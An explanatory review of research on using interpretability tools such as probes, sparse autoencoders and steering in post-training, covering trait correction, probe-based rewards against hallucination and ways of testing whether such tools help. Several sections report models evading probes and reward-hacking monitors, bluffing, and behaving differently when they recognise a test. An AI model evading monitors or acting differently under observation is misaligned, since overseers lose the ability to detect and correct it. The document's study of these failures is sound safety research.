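Reward shaping replaces the reward r with

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

Here s is the trait score, which might come from a probe or an SAE feature, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If s is 1 for flattering responses and 0 for others, setting λ = 1 cancels the extra point, so flattery stays at 10%.

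A prompt or a steering direction leaves the reward alone and supplies part of the increase itself. Suppose that the instruction to flatter raises flattery's log-odds by 1 before any training. The preference data still call for an increase of 2, but the weights now have to supply only the remaining 1. When the team removes the instruction, flattery falls to 23%. In DPO, Bhalla and colleagues express this by adding a term to the loss:

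loss = −log σ(β · Δ + λ · ΔA)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Δ is how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and ΔA is how much the prompt or the steering already favours the chosen response. The larger ΔA is, the less Δ has to grow. Filtering instead takes out the pairs that reward flattery, so the extra point shrinks or disappears.

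| Part of the incentive removed | Log-odds change left to learn | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 45% |
| Half | +1 | 23% |
| All | 0 | 10% |
| Twice the original incentive | −2 | 1.5% |

Filtering can only remove what is already in the data, so it can't produce the result in the last row. Reward shaping can, with λ = 2. A team that wants more of a trait can add the score to the reward instead of subtracting it.

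The argument for prompting assumes a fixed set of preferences. In RLVR, a flattering rollout would still earn its extra point under the prompt, so under the formula the odds of flattery would rise by the same factor. Prompting would then work only if the model learned to flatter when asked and not otherwise.

### Five planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the methods on traits they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts. They also wrote new DPO pairs for 5% of the prompts, in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. GPT-4.1 then judged how often the trained model showed the trait.

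Prompting, steering and reward shaping generally reduced the traits substantially, though the size of the reduction varied by trait. Token filtering was less reliable for every trait except goblins. The goblin trait consists of using the word "goblin", so removing a few tokens removes the training signal for it. Formality is spread across word choice, sentence length and the lack of contractions. If a trait is spread evenly over 100 tokens and the filter removes 20 of them, 80% of the signal remains. Filtering whole examples would avoid this problem, but the researchers did not test it because here it would have restored the original dataset.

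This was a favourable test, since the researchers knew exactly what they had planted.

### Formatting habits learned from Dolci

DPO on Dolci makes Llama use more bold text, tables, emoji, horizontal rules and em dashes. A text search can count all of these without a judge. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of them at a time and measured recovery, where 0% is the rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is the rate before it. If tables appeared in 5% of responses before DPO, 25% after it and 10% with a correction, the recovery would be 75%.

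Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, usually with little loss of accuracy on general tasks. Token filtering works here because formatting consists of a few tokens, such as the asterisks around a bold word. The results depended heavily on which tool supplied the score.

Most corrections also affected habits they didn't target. A linear probe trained to detect bold text, for example, acted more like a detector of decorated text in general, so using it also reduced tables and emoji. SAE features were more precise but removed less of the targeted habit. The researchers suggest that the SAE has several features for bold text, so a correction based on some of them misses the rest. The side effects are harmless if a team just wants plainer text, but a team that wants to keep tables and remove emoji would do better to combine several SAE features.

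### Refusals and narrower behaviours

Bhalla and colleagues tested safety on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in accuracy. Filtering could prevent Dolci's pairs from making a model less safe, but reward shaping could make a model safer than it was before DPO. Inoculation prompting, which had worked on the planted traits, gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it.

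Steering was less effective. In the first version, the researchers added a refusal direction while the model processed the chosen responses. After training, adding the same direction affected the model's refusal rate less, and a direction recomputed from the trained model also worked less well than usual. They suspect that the data were teaching the model to comply, so it learned to counteract the added direction. Steering worked better when they added the direction on the rejected responses instead, where training penalises refusing.

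A stronger correction can reduce accuracy. When the researchers used reward shaping to make a model more playful, playfulness rose steadily with λ, the correction strength, while accuracy fell roughly in proportion. A team should therefore try several values of λ and measure accuracy at each.

The methods were much less effective against the narrow behaviours that Bhalla and colleagues had found in Dolci: flattery about physics, crude fan fiction, recognition of benchmarks and invented links. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, even though they reported the best of the methods they tried for each behaviour, which makes the methods look better. The researchers think these behaviours are hard to separate from broader ones, such as creative writing. Sparse data are another obstacle. On general tests of sycophancy, stronger reward shaping only returned the model to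 about its level before DPO, and strengthening it further reduced accuracy.

### A probe as the reward

A probe can also supply most of the reward for tasks that no program can check. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Goodfire's probes this way to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), relies on the finding that a model's activations often indicate doubt about a claim even when the text sounds confident.

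The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Gemma answers about 20,000 factual questions, four times each. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracts about 5 million claims from the answers and checks them by searching the web. It found 23% of them unsupported.
2. One probe learns to mark which tokens form a claim. A second reads the activations across the claim and estimates the chance that it is false. A claim that scores 0.7 or more gets a flag.
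3. In a separate context, the policy learns that a grader has questioned the claim. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. Two further probes estimate whether a correction or a retraction succeeded. The researchers trained them on Gemini's grades for about 660,000 such responses. The original Gemma also checks that the response is readable and specific.
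5. The policy writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and reinforcement learning favours those with above-average rewards. Training lasted 360 steps.

Suppose that an answer says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930, two years too early. With five responses instead of 32, and invented probe scores, the rewards would be:

| Response to the flag | Probe's estimate | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
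|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the year to 1932 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.52 |
| Corrects the year to 1935 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Withdraws the year | 0.90 | 0.59 | +0.31 |
| Stands by 1930 | – | 0 | −0.28 |
| Writes garbled text | – | −0.20 | −0.48 |

Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers multiply the reward for retractions by 0.65, which reduces a reward of 0.90 to 0.59. Another adjustable penalty, set to zero here, keeps the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions. The researchers scale these differences by the spread of the whole batch, rather than the spread of each group as GRPO does. This makes the method less prone to the weakness of RFGO's proxy reward.

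The policy writes a response, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the text, and the reward probes read the copy's activations. If the probes read the policy's own activations, training could raise the reward by shifting those activations while the text stayed just as wrong. With a frozen copy, the policy can change its reward only by changing what it writes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same design to train a model that generates tasks. It also warns that a probe can classify examples accurately and still be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the current policy produces.

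### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Averaged over three training runs, the published counts break down as follows:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with its corrections and retractions inserted into the answer | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, not counting errors that the insertions resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

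The first 10 points are a side effect, since training rewarded only the responses to flagged claims, not the original answers. The next 35 come from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after reading its own correction. The last 13 come from resolving the flagged errors themselves.

Much of the reduction doesn't require training. The original Gemma achieves a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring probes and its own untrained corrections inserted. Training raises that to about 57%. The headline figure also includes test-time selection, in which the model writes 32 responses to each flag and the reward probes are used to pick the best, but this adds only one or two points. Selection helps an untrained model more. Choosing among 256 responses raises the share of caught errors it resolves from 17% to 34%, which is still well below the trained model's 52% with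 a single response.

The monitoring probe catches only about 56% of the false claims. Of those it catches, the system corrects 22%, retracts 36% and mishandles 42%. A retraction counts as a success, although it doesn't give the reader the right answer.

Training also made the model abandon true claims too easily. When the probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept it in 29% to 43% of cases, depending on the run. The trained model almost never did, because keeping a claim always earned zero reward. The system therefore wrongly changes or withdraws about one true claim per answer, which the 58% figure takes into account. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken retraction disrupted the rest of the text. In one answer, the model wrote that the legal case it was describing did not exist, then kept describing it and retracting what it wrote.

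### Benchmarks, judges and cost

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether training had harmed the model's other abilities. Nine of ten benchmark scores stayed within one point of the original model's, and the tenth, on general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. These tests could have missed a loss, though, because their set-up missed much of what the model can do. Gemma scored 23% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 84% in Google's own report. More reassuringly, the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less, and Gemini picked its answers over the original model's about half the time.

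Gemini also supplied the labels that trained the probes, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both the reward and the final score. The researchers checked more than 500 of its judgments by hand to reduce this risk.

The clearest advantage of reward probes is their lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Using Gemini with web search to grade the same 9.8 million responses would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about 90 times as much. This excludes the cost of the grades used to train the probes. At the same price per search, 660,000 of these grades would cost about $23,000, which lowers the ratio to about 13 for a single run. Later runs can reuse the probes. Labels can also be much cheaper when they don't require web searches. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the labels for a reward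 probe cost about $2.43.

Nobody trained a policy against Gemini, so the experiment doesn't show that the probes provide as good a training signal as a strong judge would. The probes did outperform a weak judge, Gemma itself. Selecting the best of 256 responses with the probes resolved 34% of caught errors, compared with 22% when Gemma selected the response. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma against its own judgments made it hallucinate more. SFT on the probes' training data was a stronger baseline, reducing hallucinations by 39% with the same monitoring and insertions, though this result comes from a single run.

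### The objection to training on interpretability

RLFR revived an old worry in AI safety, that training against a detector teaches the model to evade it. The LessWrong post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* states as a general rule that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. This would matter beyond a single training run, because developers also want to use these tools to check whether a finished model is safe. A detector that the model has learned to evade gives false reassurance, which may be worse than having no detector.

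Goodfire replies by pointing to the frozen copy. It also reports that the RLFR probe kept working through billions of tokens of training and could still detect hallucinations from the trained model's own activations.

Goodfire's second reply is a principle it calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes how each weight should change). Suppose the data reward talking like a pirate, and a team deletes the pirate direction from every update. The model will learn to represent pirate speech another way, because the data still reward it. Goodfire argues that methods should instead change what the training signal rewards, as reward shaping does.

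The third reply is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Tools that need little compute, such as SAEs and probes, would guide training, and slower, more expressive ones would examine the finished model. Goodfire admits that this is hypothetical, and that tools which share assumptions about how models store information could fail together. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, it announced this line of research along with a $150 million fundraising round.

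Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model is the best-supported solution, but only a partial one. Such a probe resembles an ordinary reward model, which is often a language model with a simple readout on its last layer. The policy can't fool the probe by altering its own hidden activations, but the policy can still find text that scores well without being right. Prasad and colleagues concede that evasion might appear with more optimisation. They think their method worked because learning to fix errors was easier than learning to fool the probe.

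### Whether probes survive

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the outcome of training against a probe depends on how a team uses it. Wong and colleagues used a fixed probe to read the activations of the model being trained, and penalised rollouts that the probe flagged as reward hacking. In most runs, the model still learned to hack. The models first found hacks that the probe had never recognised well, and later shifted their activations to lower its score. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model would have prevented the later shift, but the probe would still have missed the earlier hacks.

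The researchers found that a probe's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as more accurate real ones, because random mistakes leave no pattern to exploit. Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better but also made the model more likely to learn evasion. With more careful designs, some interventions reduced hacking to or below its level before training.

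Another remedy is to keep retraining the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models quickly evaded fixed probes and went on producing harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, the models became less harmful and more honest, with little loss of general ability. A new probe could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty in the trained models' activations. This is good evidence that training against probes doesn't always destroy the signal, although the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. The change in behaviour wasn't always what a team would want. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas instead of refusing.

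*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with a lie detector can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. The detector responded mainly to whether a statement was true, but partly to incidental features of the wording, and the researchers could fool it with a handwritten response. A policy can learn to exploit such flaws.

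Even training that ignores a probe can change its readings. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to a starting model to detect whether a question's answer could be derived, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning without using the probe. Afterwards the probe still ranked the questions well, but in runs where the model had learned to bluff, the average score for unanswerable questions had risen above the original cutoff, so a team that kept that cutoff would have misclassified many of them as answerable. Teams therefore need fresh labelled examples to recalibrate a probe during a run, whether or not the probe is part of the reward.

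The disagreement is partly about whether to do this research at all. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Neel Nanda, one of Wong's co-authors, calls it a normal area of safety research. He doesn't know whether using these methods on the most capable models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He also expects them to be very awkward to fit into the training systems of the leading developers, so he sees little immediate risk or benefit.

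## Checking whether an interpretability tool was worth using

If a model's score goes up after a team uses an interpretability tool to choose its data or adjust its reward, the team still has to find out whether the tool caused the improvement. A simpler method might have done as well, or the improvement might have been due to chance. The team also has to check the tool's explanations, because a language model can write a convincing label for almost any pattern.

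In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness. Probes, SAEs and even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every explanation against an explicit alternative.

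### Random controls

Researchers can randomise either the model or the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features got explanation scores similar to those from trained models. An explanation score measures how well a judge who has read a feature's label can tell which passages activate the feature. The scores were probably similar because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a feature can respond to the word "doctor" even if the network has learned nothing about doctors.

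Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value. In another, the encoder weights that determine what activates each feature stayed random. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The paper's headline scores are close:

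| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version supplies the closest matches, but its directions are only partly random. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The fully frozen versions explained 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7. Learning therefore improves an SAE, but the usual scores measure the improvement poorly. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will match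 almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features per activation, as Du and colleagues' SAE does, recovered 43%. Missing rare directions is a particular concern in post-training, where a team may be looking for a rare habit. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

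### Features that seemed to mark good reasoning

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, August 2026) shows how a simple text classifier can expose a misleading result. The researchers wanted to find features of good reasoning by using rewards to choose an SAE's training data. They took a public collection of GRPO rollouts with rewards from −1 to 3 and removed very short or repetitive text. They then labelled 1,000 rollouts with rewards of at least 2 "good reasoning" and 1,000 with rewards of 0.5 or less "bad reasoning", and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these rollouts. The reward affected only the choice of data, not the SAE's training objective.

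They measured how well the features separated the two classes with the silhouette score. For each rollout, a is the average distance to others in its class and b is the average distance to those in the other class:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 2 and b is 3, the score is 0.33. A score near 1 means the classes form two tight groups that are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The average score was 0.005 when all the features were included. The researchers then kept only the features that individually separated the classes, and mapped the rollouts with UMAP, a program that places similar points close together. The score rose to 0.79, and the map had two distinct clusters.

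It would be easy to present this map as a discovery about reasoning. One of the selected features responds to symbolic mathematics, and another to words such as "think", "remember" and "must". But the researchers had chosen the features because they separated these rollouts, then measured the separation on the same rollouts. They therefore tested whether simpler information could separate the classes too, using classifiers that never saw an activation:

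| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits | 0.85 |
| The same, without answer and formatting phrases | 0.83 |
| Only length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Only length | 0.60 |

On rollouts held out from training, the word-based classifier scored 0.75. The good rollouts were finished more often. Of these, 99% contained a boxed answer and 100% closed their reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones. Checking only for a boxed answer gives an AUC of (1 + 0.99 − 0.69)/2 = 0.65. A feature that responds to finished solutions would therefore look like a feature of good reasoning.

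The researchers also tried a published SAE trained on ordinary text. None of its features passed their selection threshold, and its 50 best features gave a silhouette of only 0.02 after UMAP. The earlier silhouette of 0.79 therefore depended on training an SAE on these particular rollouts. Nagilla and colleagues attribute the higher score to fitting the sample, mostly to differences in completeness.

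The evidence clearly establishes the confound, but its size is less certain. The three structural cues exceed chance by 0.20 AUC, about 59% of the word-based classifier's margin of 0.34, but their AUC has a published spread of ±0.20. Removing the answer phrases hardly affected the word-based classifier, so the classes also differ in other ways, perhaps in topic or difficulty. The paper gives no AUC for the reward-informed SAE's features, so it doesn't show whether they add any information beyond the text.

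A team could test this by taking only the rollouts with a boxed answer, about 990 good and 690 bad, and matching the good and bad ones for length and difficulty. It could then check whether the features improve predictions on unseen rollouts. Nagilla and colleagues also propose training an SAE in the same way on unfiltered rollouts, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of using this kind of text. They ran each experiment once and did not test whether the features cause better reasoning.

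### Google DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs before testing them on a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (tricks to get around a refusal) that were not in the training data. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

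An ordinary linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to handle those prompts better, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns. But a classifier with one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and one with about 20 features could fit it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

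Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found much the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covers 113 classification tasks, including some with scarce or mislabelled data. SAEs occasionally did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simple methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that early results repeatedly favoured SAEs until the team found a strong baseline. The two projects share co-authors, so they are not fully independent, but their results are more credible because both teams had hoped SAEs would outperform the simpler methods.

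Smith and colleagues responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger goal and have an objective result. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. The team thinks it lost time in 2024 by improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations without knowing how accurate a useful tool needed to be.

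*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example in which a simple steering method was worth using because it revealed a problem that existing tests had missed. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

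Critics worry that this approach favours quick results over understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that interpretability has extra overhead and is then judged against methods without it. That may be a good argument for funding basic research, but a team deciding how to use its compute needs to compare interpretability with those methods.

### Looking for patterns nobody has named

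*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that the negative results concern only tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detection and steering. In those tasks, the researcher can train a probe for the concept or ask for it in a prompt. SAE features are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information than a probe already has. If the researcher doesn't know which concept matters, they can't train a probe for it. An SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, which the researcher can search for those that predict an outcome.

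This fits much of the post-training evidence, including the fish stories that Bhalla and colleagues found in Dolci. Smith and colleagues also found SAEs helpful for debugging data. They used SAE features to discover that formatting, such as a closing bracket, distinguished their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and they corrected this before training the probes. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still described SAEs as a valuable tool.

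Discovery needs baselines too. Kantamneni and Engels also tried SAEs for finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data, and got similar results with simpler methods. For preference data, a fair baseline would be a language model that reads a few thousand pairs and proposes differences between the chosen and rejected responses. The team could then compare how many of each method's proposals hold for other pairs, at the same cost. Peng and colleagues aren't neutral, since Movva, one of the group, developed some of the SAE methods they cite as successes, but their distinction is useful for deciding where to try an SAE first.

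### Predictions, interventions and repeated runs

An explanation written after a training run can always be made to fit what happened. To avoid this, a team can write down beforehand which behaviours it expects to change and in which direction. If it predicts ten changes and gets at least nine right, flipping a coin for each would do as well only about 1% of the time. But the team also has to compare its results with trivial strategies, such as always predicting a rise. If 60% of features rise in any run, as they did in the Diplomacy study, that strategy will get nine or more right about 5% of the time.

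An explanation should also help someone predict something they have not seen. In the Diplomacy user studies, expert ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation did this.

A causal test of a feature, whether by steering or removal, should include equally large changes along random directions for comparison. Even a successful edit doesn't prove that an SAE feature is a unit the model itself uses, since Korznikov and colleagues edited facts as cleanly with soft-frozen SAEs as with trained ones. Suspected training examples can be tested by removing them and retraining, as Bhalla and colleagues did with the fish stories.

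Training runs also differ by chance, because the order of the data and the sampling of rollouts are random. Suppose the scores from repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A team that tries ten equally good methods once each and reports the best score will, on average, overstate that method's true score by about 1.4 points. Repeating the winning method with new random seeds removes this bias if the team reports only the new runs.

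### Turning activations into text

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. The team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, and now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text have proved more tractable. Anthropic now uses monitors based on these tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

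Part of the motivation for using interpretability tools is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If that trend continues, a language-model judge will become a weaker baseline, and tools that read activations will be more useful by comparison.

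*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It consists of two copies of the model under study, one that learns to describe an activation in words and another that learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate rebuilding. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents that used the tool did better than the baselines.

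A description may be untrue even if the activation can be rebuilt from it accurately, because its wording could carry information about the activation in ways that mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not directly reward faithfulness, and they checked their main examples with other methods. As a random control, a team could also swap the descriptions of two transcripts and see whether a judge finds the wrong description as convincing as the right one.

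### Who supplies the evidence

Much of the favourable evidence on using interpretability in post-training comes from Goodfire, which sells these tools. This evidence includes the predictions from Dolci, the reward-hacking probes and the feature rewards that reduced hallucinations. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Goodfire therefore has strong reasons to publish successes. However, its researchers also publish limitations, and Tigges and colleagues appropriately include random-direction baselines as controls in their work on neurons.

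Work by other researchers supports some of Goodfire's findings, though it didn't repeat the same experiments. Movva and colleagues found a bias against refusals in other preference data, and Jiang and colleagues trained their own probes, which detected reward hacking accurately. Ai2's data and checkpoints are public, so anyone can repeat the safety comparison for the Olmo models. The R² of 0.9 and the 58% reduction in hallucinations don't have comparable outside support.

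Other results are easier to check because more of the work is public. Kantamneni and Engels published their code, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code and trained tools for popular open models. Open release also lets outsiders improve a method. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. The new version includes an improvement from a LessWrong post, and the code is public.

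Other results have not carried over well so far, such as the competing data-selection methods that Jing and colleagues tried on a new dataset and the reward-seeking first found in o3.

### A checklist for a claimed gain of three points

Suppose a team uses SAE features to choose 20,000 of 100,000 math problems for training. After GRPO on these problems, its model solves 53% of 500 test problems, compared with 50% after GRPO on a random 20,000. The team has run each method once. These numbers are invented.

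1. **Repeat the runs.** The first model solved 58 problems that the second missed, and the second solved 43 that the first missed. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 16% of the time. The team trains five new models with each method, and the average gain falls to 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.6.
2. **Separate correctness from form.** The team regrades the answers without requiring a box and gives every model a higher token limit. The gain stays at about two points, so formatting and unfinished responses do not explain it.
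3. **Try a simple baseline.** The team measures pass rates with eight attempts per problem, drops the problems that the model always or never solves, and chooses 20,000 of the rest at random.
4. **Randomise the tool.** The team runs the full selection method again with random directions in place of the SAE's features.
5. **Test a prediction.** The SAE method picked twice as many geometry problems as random selection did, so before the new runs the team predicted that geometry would improve most. It improved by 0.5 points, while number theory improved by four.
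6. **Test the cause.** The team replaces the extra geometry problems with others that have similar pass rates, and retrains. Accuracy hardly changes, so the extra geometry was not responsible for the gain.
7. **Count all the compute.** The team includes the trial attempts and the SAE's own training, which SAERL's published comparison left out. It also gives random selection the same total compute, by training for twice as many steps.

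| Training data | Average accuracy over five runs | GPU-hours for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.2% | 400 |
| Random selection, twice the steps | 51.4% | 800 |
| Pass-rate filter | 51.8% | 460 |
| Selection with random directions | 52.0% | 500 |
| Selection with SAE features | 52.3% | 800, including 300 to train the SAE |

The pass-rate filter provides 1.6 of the 2.1 points that remained after repeated runs. The learned features add 0.3 points over random directions, well within the margin of error. With a standard deviation of 0.9 points between runs, the team would need about 140 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

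The team should use the pass-rate filter. Downloading a suitable SAE, if one is available, would reduce the compute for the feature-based method from 800 GPU-hours to 500, but there is still no good evidence that this method selects better problems. The SAE could still be worth using for another purpose. For example, if one of its clusters turned out to contain 2,000 problems with wrong reference answers, the team could correct those answers.
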